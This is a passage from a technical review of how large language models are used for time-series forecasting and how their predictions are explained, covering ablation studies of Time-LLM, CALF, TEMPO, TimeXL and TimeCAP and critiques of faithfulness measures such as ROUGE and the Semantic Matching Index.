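In *Temporal Data Meets LLM*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to forecast weekly and monthly returns for the companies in the NASDAQ-100 share index. They sorted weekly price changes into 12 bins, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. Each prompt contained a company profile, eight weeks of returns and news summaries, and in some versions examples from three similar companies. GPT-4 had written the profile and the summaries and chosen the similar companies, so it had shaped much of the evidence for its own forecasts.

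GPT-4 had to write a summary of next week's news, then keywords, then the predicted return, and the summary and keywords were meant to explain the return. The explanation is therefore also a forecast of the news that will accompany the price change. Because the summary comes first, it can influence the predicted return. Xie and colleagues' prompt ruled this out by putting the answer before the explanation.

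The weekly test covered 100 companies over the 52 weeks to June 4, 2023. With examples and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 got the direction right 66.5% of the time. Gradient boosting trees with about 300 input features were right 60.8% of the time, and ARMA-GARCH, a standard statistical model of returns and their volatility, 52.4%. On monthly returns, GPT-4 reached 69.5% and the trees 56.4%. Yu and colleagues used the list of companies from June 1, 2023, so any company that had dropped out of the index during the year is missing. This could favour optimistic forecasts, though every method was tested on the same list.

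Yu and colleagues' main example is Apple in the first week of May 2023. GPT-4 first predicted that the shares would rise by up to 1%, and its summary mentioned expansion in India, a new headset and worries about upcoming earnings. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, it predicted a rise of 1 to 2% and wrote that Wall Street expected strong earnings. The shares rose 2 to 3% that week, when Apple's results beat expectations. The researchers say that with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 caught a point about earnings that it had missed before, but the first summary did mention earnings, as a cause for worry rather than optimism. A single pair of replies can't show whether this change in interpretation caused the change in forecast.

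Yu and colleagues graded the explanations by comparing them with GPT-4's summaries of the news that followed. They used ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words two texts share, and ROUGE-2, which does the same for pairs of adjacent words. Step-by-step prompting gave the best weekly ROUGE-1 for summaries (0.2414) but a lower ROUGE-2 (0.0543) than the simplest prompt (0.0675).

ROUGE measures skill at predicting news, which has little to do with faithfulness. If GPT-4's forecast for Apple really depended on the headset, a faithful summary about the headset would score badly, because that week's news was about earnings. A summary that mentioned earnings only because the date was on the calendar would score better. Yu, Chen and Lu (2023) acknowledge in the version of *Harnessing LLMs for Temporal Data* published that December that they had not thoroughly examined invented content or the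 explanations that accompanied failed forecasts.

### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-4 beat the simple methods in one study, while ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) roughly matched or trailed them in the other. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this difference. GPT-4 was a stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo, weekly news summaries may be more informative than tweets, and next-day movements may be harder to predict than weekly ones.

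The disagreement about step-by-step reasoning is easier to resolve. Reasoning raised GPT-4's weekly accuracy from 65.8% to 66.5% and its monthly accuracy from 65.3% to 69.5%, while ChatGPT's accuracy fell on two of three datasets. Because ChatGPT had to answer before it reasoned, whereas GPT-4 could reason first, Xie and colleagues' result is weak evidence against the idea that reasoning helps forecasting.

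Yu and colleagues call language models "natural explainers" and treat the steps a model writes out as showing how it reached its decision. *Revolutionizing Finance with LLMs* (2024) takes a similar view, describing GPT-4's rationales as a window into its "thought process". *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) still finds no consensus on how to evaluate explanations of time series.

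Researchers can learn what drives a model's forecasts without asking the model to explain them. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) uses regression to relate ChatGPT's forecasts to each share's past returns. The latest return had by far the largest coefficient, 33.69, against 9.66 for the one before it, so ChatGPT was extrapolating from recent performance. Yet the latest return had no clear relation to the return that followed. The regression describes many forecasts together, so it can't show why ChatGPT made any one of them.

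### TEMPO's additive explanation

None of these prompts would work on a model that takes patches as vectors, because its output layer produces numbers instead of words. Restoring the language model's original output layer would not help much, because the model was trained on time series only to forecast them accurately, not to describe them in words.

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TEMPO*, looked for an explanation in the structure of the forecast instead. Their system splits a series into three parts that add up to the original: a slow trend, a repeating season and a residual, which is whatever remains. For hourly temperatures in spring, the trend would be the gradual warming, the season the daily cycle, and the residual an odd cold afternoon. TEMPO cuts each part into patches, puts a short trainable prompt in front of each, and feeds all three to GPT-2 in a row. It then separates GPT-2's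 output by position, converts each piece to numbers and adds them:

Ŷ = Ŷ_T + Ŷ_S + Ŷ_R.

A forecast of 21°C might consist of 15 degrees from the trend, 5 from the season and 1 from the residual. These add up exactly to the forecast, but the labels are not fully reliable because GPT-2 lets each position draw on the positions before it. The season's output can depend on the trend's patches, and the residual's output on all three parts, so the 5 degrees attributed to the season may partly reflect the trend. Cao and colleagues mention using a separate GPT-2 for each part, which would have prevented this mixing, but chose to run the parts together.

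To measure the influence of each part, they fitted a second model to GPT-2's output, a generalized additive model:

g(Y) = F₀ + F_T(x_T) + F_S(x_S) + F_R(x_R) + interaction terms.

Each F is a function of one part of the input, and the interaction terms cover effects that depend on several parts. SHAP values computed from this model average a part's contribution over all combinations of the other parts. On ETTm1, a standard electricity dataset, the seasonal part contributed most, while the trend's contribution was fairly stable.

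The additive model is a surrogate, so the SHAP values describe GPT-2 only as far as the surrogate imitates it. Cao and colleagues don't report how closely it does so in their main results. On ETTm1, the average squared error was 0.501 for the full system, 0.506 without the prompts, and 0.575 without either the prompts or the split. This is good evidence that splitting the series improves forecasts, but it doesn't confirm that the season matters most. A more direct test would be to replace the season with one from another week and measure how much the forecast changes.

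Even with perfect fidelity, the explanation would be coarse. An engineer would learn that a forecast of high load came mostly from the daily cycle, but not which earlier days GPT-2 relied on or whether one faulty reading distorted the result.

### Attention as principal component analysis

Tian Zhou and colleagues, who built GPT4TS, offered a more general explanation in 2023. As Cao and colleagues summarize it, a self-attention layer naturally learns a transformation similar to principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For patches of a humidity record, the first direction might be the overall level and the second whether humidity is rising or falling. A few numbers, one for each direction, can then describe each patch.

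The method works the same way on vectors from words and from weather readings. If attention resembles the method, that would help explain why layers trained on text can process a time series at all. But the argument applies equally to every input, so it cannot explain why a model predicted rain on one day and not the next. It also concerns only attention, and GPT-2 has other layers.

Principal components may not match anything a forecaster would recognize. Cao and colleagues prove that if trend and season overlap, no set of directions at right angles can separate them completely. Take four readings with a trend of 1, 2, 3, 4 and a season of 1, 1, −1, −1. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding gives 1 + 2 − 3 − 4 = −4. The sum would be zero if the two did not overlap, so at least one direction must contain some of both. This is why Cao and colleagues split the series before passing it to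 GPT-2. The proof is about directions in general, and its application to GPT-2 depends on Zhou and colleagues' analogy.

### The 2024 proposal

Jiang and colleagues reviewed this work in their 2024 survey of language models for time series. They credit Yu and colleagues with explainable forecasts, but in their section on future research they write that existing models are typically black boxes whose output lacks explainability. The two statements are compatible if the second refers mainly to models that take vectors as input, though the survey doesn't draw that distinction.

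The survey's proposed remedy is two sentences long. It suggests exploring prototypes and gradients to interpret a language model's output, and using distillation to train "an explainable student model". It reports no experiment and gives no design. Gradient methods could not be used on closed models such as GPT-4. The survey also does not say what kind of student would be explainable, or how to check that the student's reasons matched the teacher's.

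The survey cites *Enhanced Scalable Graph Neural Network via Knowledge Distillation* (Mai, Chang and colleagues, 2025) for the student, dating it to 2023, before the final journal version. Graph neural networks process linked items, such as the junctions of a road network. The title refers to making these networks scale and mentions neither explanation nor time series. The paper appears to use distillation in Hinton and colleagues' original sense, as a way to save computation. It may support the idea that a student can learn from a teacher, but it is not evidence that the student will be easier to understand.

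The proposal is best read as a list of things to try. Jiang and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the survey, later tried prototypes in TimeXL.

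## Tests of what the language model and its text contribute, 2024–2025

Suppose a forecaster built on GPT-2 predicts rain, and its developers explain that GPT-2 learned from its training text that humid air and falling pressure bring storms. If the forecasts are just as accurate without GPT-2, the explanation wrongly attributes their accuracy to GPT-2. From 2024, several teams ran such tests, called ablations, in which they removed or scrambled one part of a system and compared the errors. Time-LLM suited these tests because it uses text in two ways.

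### How Time-LLM works

Like other patch-fed systems, Time-LLM first rescales each quantity's record to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and turns it into patch vectors. It then rewrites each patch as a mixture of the language model's word vectors.

GPT-2, one of the language models *Time-LLM* can use, has a vector for each of its 50,257 tokens. A trainable layer condenses these into a much smaller set of vectors, such as 100 or 1,000, called text prototypes. Each is a weighted sum of all the token vectors. Unlike the prototypes in ProSeNet, which are typical cases such as stored heartbeats, a text prototype doesn't represent any past day that a user could look up to see what it means.

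The mixing step is called cross-attention. For patch vectors X and text prototypes E′, it computes

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, where Q = XW_Q, K = E′W_K and V = E′W_V.

The three W matrices are trainable, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. Each entry of QKᵀ scores how well one patch matches one text prototype, and the softmax turns a patch's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three text prototypes give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

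Time-LLM puts a text prompt in front of the rewritten patches. The prompt describes the dataset, states the task and lists statistics such as the minimum, maximum, median and trend direction. The frozen language model processes the prompt and patches together. Time-LLM then discards the outputs for the prompt, and a linear layer converts the outputs for the patches into a forecast.

The attention weights in *Time-LLM* appear to explain its predictions directly. One illustration describes a patch as "short up then down steadily". In the paper's case study, only a few of 100 text prototypes received much weight, and a random sample of ten seemed most relevant to words that describe time series. Removing the text prototypes raised the error by 9.2% on average, and removing the prompt raised it by more than 8%. But these ablations always kept some language model, and the paper includes a version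 without one only in its comparison of speed and memory.

### Removing the language model

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, supplied the missing comparison by testing Time-LLM, GPT4TS and CALF (another system built on GPT-2) against versions without the language model. They built three such versions of each system. One had nothing in place of the language model, one had a single attention layer, and one had a single transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times. The new layers started from random weights, so they had no pretraining on language. The tests covered 13 datasets, including road traffic, flu cases and exchange rates.

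The table gives the average squared error for Time-LLM and its rebuilt versions on four of the datasets. Lower is better.

| Dataset | Time-LLM | No language model | One attention layer | One transformer block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electricity transformers, hourly) | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| Weather | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.226 |
| Electricity use | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.161 |
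| Covid deaths | 0.189 | 0.198 | 0.086 | 0.079 |

With two error measures, there were 26 comparisons for each system. A rebuilt version did best in all 26 for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for GPT4TS. These counts overstate the evidence against the originals, because each original was compared with three rebuilt versions. If all four versions were equally good, a rebuilt one would come first about three-quarters of the time, or in 19.5 cases out of 26, so the GPT4TS result is what chance would produce. A fairer count compares Time-LLM only with the version that has nothing in the language model's place. Time-LLM did worse in 16 of those comparisons, better in nine and the same in one.

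The language model brought no visible gain in accuracy and made training much slower. On the weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the rebuilt versions took about two.

Tan and colleagues also kept CALF's architecture but gave GPT-2 random weights before training, removing what it had learned from text. Of the four combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning they tried, the randomly initialized version had the lowest error in eight of 16 comparisons and the original in three, though the margins were tiny. With a tenth of the training data, where prior knowledge should help most, Time-LLM and its rebuilt versions performed about equally well.

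Another test shuffled the input readings. Shuffling should raise a model's error more if the model has learned from language how to use order. On ETTh1, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 51.8% with the language model and by 56.0% without it. On the flu data, Time-LLM's error rose by 99.0%, compared with 73 to 77% for the rebuilt versions. Tan and colleagues conclude that language models have no special ability to represent order, but the flu result suggests otherwise.

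### Keeping the language model and removing the text

In *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models*, Sun, Qian and Tsang (2025) kept the language model in Time-LLM and removed the text prototypes, the prompt or both. The table gives the squared error with neither kind of text and with both.

| Language model and text | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
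|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no text | 0.419 | 0.368 | 0.359 | 0.262 |
| GPT-2, prompt and text prototypes | 0.448 | 0.366 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Llama 2, no text | 0.442 | 0.380 | 0.362 | 0.282 |
| Llama 2, prompt and text prototypes | 0.434 | 0.370 | 0.368 | 0.268 |

Whether text helps depends on the language model. Over seven datasets, GPT-2 did best overall with no text. Llama 2 gained from text. On each of four datasets, at least one version with a prompt, text prototypes or both beat the version with neither, but the best Llama 2 version did no better than GPT-2 with no text. BERT also gained from text, while OPT models did worst with a prompt alone.

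With a tenth of the training data, Time-LLM again did best overall without text. Text helped slightly when the model forecast a dataset it had not trained on. For example, the model trained on ETTh1 had an error of 0.338 on ETTh2 with both kinds of text and 0.344 with neither.

CALF uses text differently. According to *CALF* (2024), the system treats each whole series, such as the humidity record, as one token and trains with two copies of GPT-2. The text copy receives the series as a mixture of word vectors, much as in Time-LLM, but with 500 principal components of the vocabulary instead of learned text prototypes. The series copy receives the series' own vectors and learns small adjustments to its weights. Training minimizes

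L = L_forecast + λ₁ L_feature + λ₂ L_output,

where L_forecast is the forecasting error, and the other two terms penalize differences between the copies in their intermediate layers and in their outputs. This resembles distillation, with the text copy as the teacher. Once training ends, the forecast comes from the series copy alone.

Sun and colleagues trained CALF without the text copy and got a lower squared error on four of seven datasets. The full system did better on ETTh1, electricity use and traffic, so the text copy may help training on some data. *CALF* presents its attention maps, which link series to words such as "trend" and "seasonality", as evidence of interpretability. The maps come from the step that feeds the text copy. They may reflect something about training, but a strong link to "seasonality" can't be the reason for any forecast the finished system makes.

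### Random words in the prompt

Sun and colleagues tested whether Time-LLM uses the meaning of its prompt by replacing increasing shares of the prompt with random values and measuring the squared error. If the model uses that meaning, its error should rise as more of the prompt is replaced.

| Share of prompt replaced | GPT-2, ETTh1 | GPT-2, ETTh2 | Llama 2, ETTh1 | Llama 2, ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
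| 0% | 0.448 | 0.366 | 0.440 | 0.373 |
| 10% | 0.441 | 0.367 | 0.449 | 0.375 |
| 40% | 0.447 | 0.366 | 0.455 | 0.378 |
| 70% | 0.453 | 0.366 | 0.471 | 0.387 |
| 100% | 0.466 | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.392 |

With GPT-2, randomly replacing a tenth of the prompt slightly improved the forecasts for ETTh1, and replacing all of it made them about 4% worse. The forecasts for ETTh2 did not change. Llama 2 looks more sensitive to the text, since its error on ETTh2 rose steadily as more of the prompt was replaced, but on ETTh1 it did almost as well with a completely random prompt as with the real one. Randomly replacing the word vectors behind the text prototypes had similarly uneven effects.

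Some of these differences are probably noise. The intact Llama 2 system appears in three of the experiments, with errors on ETTh1 of 0.431, 0.434 and 0.440. If results can vary by 0.009 without any change to the text, the improvement from 0.448 to 0.441 is too small to interpret, and only the larger differences are informative. Even those may not come from language, because the prompt contains the series' minimum, maximum, median and trend, and randomizing it also destroys that information.

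### What the text prototypes resemble

Sun and colleagues then looked for meaning in the text prototypes by finding the token whose vector was nearest to each one. These tokens generally had nothing to do with time series, and many of the prototypes were near-duplicates. In the cross-attention step, the highest-weighted token for most patches was "the", and one patch's top five included "externalToEVA" twice. After this step, the tokens nearest to the patches included "beetle", "Mania" and "StreamerBot".

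They also compared the text prototypes with 80 words about time series, such as "seasonality", and 80 unrelated words, such as "book" and "food". The text prototypes were no closer to one group than to the other. This comparison is better evidence than the case study in *Time-LLM*, because a prototype's match with "seasonality" means little if it matches "food" just as well.

Their last check examined attention between the prompt and the patches inside GPT-2. In the final layer, patches attended mostly to other patches and prompt tokens to other prompt tokens. Almost the only link between the two was the first token of the prompt, an opening angle bracket. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the bracket was the most important token to GPT-2. More likely, it drew attention because it came first. Language models often put heavy attention on the first token, and later researchers exclude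 that position from their measurements for this reason. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so the first token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the prompt, and attending to it can't give the patches information such as when electricity use peaks. Earlier layers could still have passed that information on.

### The Semantic Matching Index

Perhaps the words are odd but consistent. If every patch near "beetle" showed a sharp rise, "beetle" would work as a private code for a sharp rise. Sun and colleagues designed the Semantic Matching Index (SMI) to measure this. They label each patch with its k nearest tokens, in order, and group the patches that share a label. They then compute m statistical features of each patch, such as its autocorrelation, which measures how strongly readings resemble earlier ones. For n groups T₁ to Tₙ,

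D_intra = Σᵢ Σₖ σₖ(Tᵢ)

D_inter = Σ_{i<j} Σₖ |μₖ(Tᵢ) − μₖ(Tⱼ)|

SMI = 1 − exp(−b · a · D_inter / D_intra).

Here k indexes the features, and μₖ(Tᵢ) and σₖ(Tᵢ) are the mean and standard deviation of feature k within a group. The constants are a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, and the SMI is defined as 1 if D_intra is zero. A high score means that patches with the same label are alike and patches with different labels are not. If D_inter is 20 times D_intra, the SMI is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63.

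The index reached 1 with four-token labels when Time-LLM used BERT and with 11-token labels when it used GPT-2. Sun and colleagues suggest that language models may differ in how well they understand time series, but the index doesn't measure understanding. Long enough labels put every patch in its own group, which makes D_intra zero and the score 1, whatever the tokens are. D_inter also sums over n(n − 1)/2 pairs of groups while D_intra sums over only n groups, so splitting the patches more finely tends to raise the score. Replacing "rising" with "beetle" throughout would leave the index unchanged. The index can show that labels are used consistently, but a user would still need to be told what they mean.

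Patches and words can also be close for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Lifting Manifolds to Mitigate Pseudo-Alignment in LLM4TS* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between patch vectors and word vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was mostly between −0.1 and 0.1 before the vectors passed through GPT-2 and above 0.9 afterwards, because GPT-2's layers push all vectors into a narrow cone. Patches are especially susceptible because they vary so little that 21 principal components describe them well, while words need 712 of a possible 768. Zheng and colleagues call the result pseudo-alignment. Looking up the words nearest to a patch after GPT-2 has processed it therefore mostly measures this narrowing.

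### When pretraining on language does help

The early tests trained each system on one dataset at a time. Later work found that language pretraining helped when models were trained on many datasets together.

In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained Google's language model T5 on a large collection of time series, starting from either its language weights or random ones. The language weights did better at all three model sizes and with all three ways of encoding the numbers, and the gap remained at the end of training. But better language skills did not mean better forecasts. A version of T5 also trained to follow instructions did worse than the plain one throughout, and at first worse than random weights.

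Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) replied most directly to Tan and colleagues in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*. They trained GPT-2 systems on 55 datasets at once and tested them on held-out parts of ten of these and on seven datasets not used in training. The table gives the squared error for a design that, like Time-LLM, turns patches into mixtures of word vectors and freezes GPT-2.

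| Dataset | In training? | With pretrained GPT-2 | Without GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Yes | 0.447 | 0.438 |
| Traffic | Yes | 0.401 | 0.377 |
| Weather | Yes | 0.225 | 0.240 |
| Exchange rates | Yes | 0.332 | 0.385 |
| Wind | No | 1.015 | 1.447 |
| NASDAQ | No | 0.735 | 1.854 |
| ZafNoo | No | 0.547 | 0.512 |

Pretrained GPT-2 gave the lowest error on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones. It helped most where the distribution of values shifts over time, as it does for NASDAQ share prices. It did not help on the other four familiar datasets (ETTh1, ETTm1, traffic and electricity use). Tan and colleagues had used all four, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

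Qiu and colleagues also trained a router that sends each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. It sent 14% of patches through GPT-2 for electricity use and 65% for NASDAQ. These routing decisions are more useful for explaining predictions than any map of nearby words, because what GPT-2 learned has no effect on a patch that goes around it. They don't show what GPT-2 did with the other patches.

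In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) argue that text has its own repetition, trends and cycles, and that forecasting reuses a language model's machinery for tracking them. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast time series, and found that a copy with random weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same error. They then fed encyclopedia text to the original model and used one fixed weighted sum to turn its internal state at each token into a number. The resulting curves looked like real time series and matched 686 different ones from a bank of 10,000. With random weights the number of matches fell to 54, and with random tokens as input it fell to four. They believe that the geometry of the model's internal states transfers to forecasting, rather than knowledge of what the series are about. Their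 forecasting set-up makes that almost inevitable, since the model receives only unlabelled numbers, with nothing to indicate whether they are pressures or prices.

Knowledge of the subject is more likely to help when the text, such as a doctor's notes, contains information that the numbers lack, but even then the gains are uneven. *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 14 datasets with accompanying text. Models given only the series had the lowest squared error on six of the datasets. Adding text to Chronos cut its error on a medical dataset from 0.596 to 0.497 but raised it on a weather dataset from 0.184 to 0.248.

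It is still unclear what the language model and its text contribute. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence as mixed and notes that the studies follow different protocols. It recommends comparisons that hold the data, preprocessing, tuning effort and random seeds fixed.

### What an explainer may credit to the language model

These results limit how developers can explain the predictions of language models that forecast from patches. To claim that a forecast is good because the model understands weather, a developer would need to show that the same system does worse on similar data without its language pretraining. Even then, the benefit may come from a general skill at following patterns. The developer also can't present the words nearest to a patch as the model's reasons.

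The ablations are weaker evidence about any single forecast. Tan and colleagues trained a new system each time they removed the language model, and a new system can reach the same accuracy in a different way. Their results show that the language model was unnecessary, but the original Time-LLM still sends every patch through LLaMA, so each of its forecasts depends on LLaMA's output. Changing the prompt while keeping the trained system is a better way to explain one forecast. If the prompt gives noon as the time of peak electricity use, an explainer can change "noon" to "midnight", keep the statistics the same and see whether the predicted peak moves.

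## Explanation by learned prototypes, 2025–2026

The words nearest to a patch explain a forecast poorly because they may have no effect on it. Prototypes avoid this problem when the model computes its prediction from the input's similarity to them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built forecasters that work this way and looked for ways to combine prototypes with language models. But the prototypes often explain a smaller network that runs alongside the language model, which leaves the language model's contribution to the prediction unexplained.

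### How TimeXL compares a day with past ones

Jiang and colleagues presented TimeXL at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It combines a prototype network, called the encoder, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that they prompt in three ways. For the New York rain task, the encoder receives 24 hours of readings and the weather report that GPT-4 wrote from them. A filter slides along the readings and turns each eight-hour segment into a vector. If it moves one hour at a time, it produces 17 overlapping segments from the 24 hours. BERT, a small language model, turns the report's tokens into vectors, and another filter condenses each run of 12 tokens into one vector.

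The encoder compares these vectors with stored prototypes for rain and for no rain. Some prototypes are stretches of readings and others are phrases from reports. Jiang and colleagues call the phrases text prototypes, but each one comes from a real report, unlike the mixtures of word vectors that go by that name in Time-LLM. The similarity formula is the one from ProSeNet, applied to segments instead of whole sequences:

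sᵢ = maxⱼ exp(−‖zⱼ − pᵢ‖²),

where pᵢ is a prototype and z₁, z₂ and so on are the day's segment vectors. Each prototype's similarity therefore comes from the one segment that matches it best. The encoder multiplies the similarities by weights that can't be negative, adds them up to get a score for each outcome, and converts the scores into probabilities.

Suppose there is just one prototype for each outcome. The squared distance to the closest segment is 0.1 for the rain prototype and 1.2 for the dry one, so the similarities are e^−0.1 = 0.905 and e^−1.2 = 0.301. With a weight of 3 on each, the scores are 2.71 for rain and 0.90 for no rain, and the probability of rain is

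e^2.71 / (e^2.71 + e^0.90) ≈ 0.86.

Anyone can check how much the rain prototype mattered by removing it, which would reduce the rain score to 0 and the probability to 0.29. The similarities also contain information that the probability lacks. The probability would be 0.5 whether both similarities were 0.9, because the day closely resembled both prototypes, or 0.01, because it resembled neither. Resembling neither is a good reason to distrust the forecast.

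Training minimizes four terms:

L = L_class + λ₁L_cluster + λ₂L_evidence + λ₃L_diversity.

L_class penalizes wrong predictions. The clustering loss adds up the squared distance from each segment to its nearest prototype, which pulls prototypes toward common patterns. It would not affect a prototype far from every segment, because that prototype would never be the nearest one. The evidence loss therefore adds the squared distance from each prototype to its nearest segment. The diversity loss penalizes pairs of prototypes that are closer together than a set minimum. The encoder predicted best with all the terms, and its accuracy hardly depended on their weights. On the rain task, AUROC stayed between 0.727 and 0.740 as Jiang and colleagues varied each weight λ from 0.1 to 0.3.

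Finally, as with ProtoPNet, the training procedure moves each prototype onto the nearest real training segment from its own class.

### What GPT-4o adds

GPT-4o first predicts "rain" or "not rain". Its prompt contains the whole new report and the best-matching phrase prototypes, each with the matching phrase from the report, the similarity and the prototype's outcome. TimeXL then takes a weighted average of the encoder's probability and GPT-4o's prediction, which counts as 1 or 0.

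The other two jobs are reflection and refinement. In reflection, GPT-4o reads batches of training reports with their predictions and true outcomes, and writes guidelines on which phrases led to correct predictions and which were misleading. In refinement, it rewrites the reports to follow the guidelines, and the encoder is trained again on the rewritten reports. One or two rounds bring most of the benefit. Jiang and colleagues keep the guidelines that work best on validation data, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite every new report before it goes into the encoder or the prediction prompt.

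The guidelines are a useful by-product because experts can read and dispute them. Those for deaths from flu and pneumonia include a warning that forecasts went wrong when reports stressed a rising trend even though the death ratio was still below the 7.84% threshold. An epidemiologist could check that advice against the records. But GPT-4o's statements that a phrase "led to" a prediction are guesses, because the reflection prompt doesn't include the encoder's similarities.

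### Results

Jiang and colleagues tested TimeXL on four datasets.

| Dataset | Series | Text | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 24 hours of 5 quantities | GPT-4's report | Will it rain in the next 24 hours? |
| Finance | 5 business days of 15 prices and indices | News articles | Will a raw material's price rise or fall by more than 1% the next day, or neither? |
| Flu tests | 20 weeks of 6 quantities | GPT-4's report | Will next week's share of positive tests be above average? |
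| Flu and pneumonia deaths | 20 weeks of 4 quantities | GPT-4's report | Will next week's death ratio be above average? |

The TimeXL paper reports a relative improvement in AUROC of up to 8.9%. This maximum comes from the rain task, where AUROC rose from 0.742 for the best competing method to 0.808. On Finance, two competing methods had a higher AUROC than TimeXL. On flu tests TimeXL reached 0.996, but this is weak evidence of its merits, since Lee and colleagues had already reached 0.995 with TimeCAP on a dataset of only 427 cases.

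Jiang and colleagues also adapted TimeXL to forecast the raw material's price itself, which shows more clearly what each part contributes. The table gives the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Encoder with series prototypes only | 4.287 |
| Encoder with series and phrase prototypes | 4.198 |
| GPT-4o with series and news | 4.600 |
| GPT-4o with series, news and prototypes | 4.352 |
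| Full TimeXL | 4.161 |
| TimeCAP, the best of 18 competing methods | 4.456 |

The encoder alone had an error within 1% of the full system's, so a company that had to justify its price forecasts could leave out GPT-4o's answer with almost no loss of accuracy. The version with only series prototypes, which needs no language model, had an error 3% higher than the full system's but still lower than any competitor's.

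Combining the encoder and GPT-4o seems to matter more on the rain task. The encoder alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.757 across the prototype lengths tested, and GPT-4o alone reached 0.739 with ten prototypes in its prompt. Most of the gain to 0.808 therefore probably comes from averaging their predictions, and the prototypes can fully explain only one of the two models.

### What the similarities leave out

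Suppose the encoder gives rain a probability of 0.86, as in the example above, but GPT-4o answers "not rain". With equal weights the average is 0.43, so TimeXL forecasts a dry day. The explanation still shows a close match with a rainy day. That match did push the forecast toward rain, but GPT-4o's answer outweighed it, and GPT-4o gave no reason for that answer.

GPT-4o also reads only text in these classification tasks. If the humidity jumps at 3 p.m. and the report doesn't mention it, the jump can affect the encoder's probability but not GPT-4o's answer. A chart of the matching humidity records therefore can't explain that answer. (The price-forecasting version does put the series in the prompt.)

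Even within the encoder, some of the phrase prototypes explain less than they seem to. One dry-day prototype reads "suggest a likelihood of dry weather", and one for rain includes "low-pressure system that could lead to worsening weather". Both phrases contain a forecast that GPT-4 made while writing the report. A match with either phrase shows that the encoder relied on that forecast, but not which readings GPT-4 based it on.

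The rewriting adds another step between the readings and the explanation. In one Finance example, the price was about to fall. The explanation for the original news displayed four phrase matches: one with a prototype for rising prices, two with neutral prototypes and one with a prototype for falling prices. The prediction was "neutral". GPT-4o then rewrote the news to give more weight to weak demand and thin margins. After that, all four matches were with prototypes for falling prices, and the prediction was correct. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that refinement filters out noise, which may well be true. But the explanation shows a trader how the encoder responded to GPT-4o's version of the news, which was more one-sided than the original.

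Jiang and colleagues ran the rewriting at a temperature of 0.7, at which GPT-4o picks its words partly at random, so the same report could come out differently on a second run and match different prototypes. Rewriting one report 20 times and counting how often the top matches stayed the same would show how far to trust them.

The series prototypes avoid these problems but are coarse. Each one covers all the quantities at once, so a meteorologist can't tell from a match whether humidity or wind direction was responsible. On Finance, accuracy was best with prototypes five business days long, the length of the entire input, so the explanation is only that one week resembles another across 15 charts.

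### Prototypes as hints for GPT-4o

Jiang and colleagues tested the explanations quantitatively in only one way, by measuring how much they help GPT-4o make predictions. They varied the number of prototypes in the prediction prompt from zero to ten. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.645 to 0.667 on the rain task and from 0.496 to 0.544 on Finance. Jiang and colleagues treat the improvement as a proxy for explanation quality, because better explanations should help more.

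The test shows that the prototypes influence GPT-4o's answers, which has not been shown for most written rationales. But each prototype comes with its outcome and a similarity score, so GPT-4o could do better by counting how many of the listed outcomes were "rain", without considering whether the phrases had anything in common with the new report. Replacing the phrases with random ones while keeping the outcomes and scores would test this. If the improvement remained, GPT-4o would be using the outcomes and scores from the encoder's matches and ignoring the phrases.

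Jiang and colleagues also suggest asking a language model to rate how relevant and helpful the explanations are. Such ratings would measure plausibility.

### A past case chosen by the language model

TimeCAP, which came before TimeXL and shares several of its authors, has no learned prototypes. Its encoder finds the five training days whose vectors are closest to the new day's, and GPT-4 receives those days' reports and outcomes. GPT-4 then predicts the new day's outcome and picks the most relevant of the five cases, a method Lee and colleagues call explicit interpretation. For the New York day on which GPT-4 had argued both for and against rain, it picked September 4, 2014, whose report describes similar humidity, pressure and wind. A user can then compare the actual readings for the two days, which a written argument alone does not allow.

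GPT-4 received the five cases, and they seem to have affected its answers. Averaged over three cities, its F1 score was 0.591 without cases and 0.615 with them. Always predicting the most common outcome among the cases scored only 0.555, so GPT-4 was not just copying that outcome. It is unknown whether the case GPT-4 picked mattered more than the other four. Its choice is another statement about its own reasoning, and the resemblance between the two reports makes the choice plausible whether or not it is faithful. Lee and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would delete each case in turn, ask GPT-4 again, and compare the effect of deleting the chosen case with that of deleting each of the others.

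TimeCAP also averages GPT-4's answer with its encoder's prediction. The encoder has no prototypes, so users get no explanation of its contribution to the forecast.

### Forecasts made of typical curves

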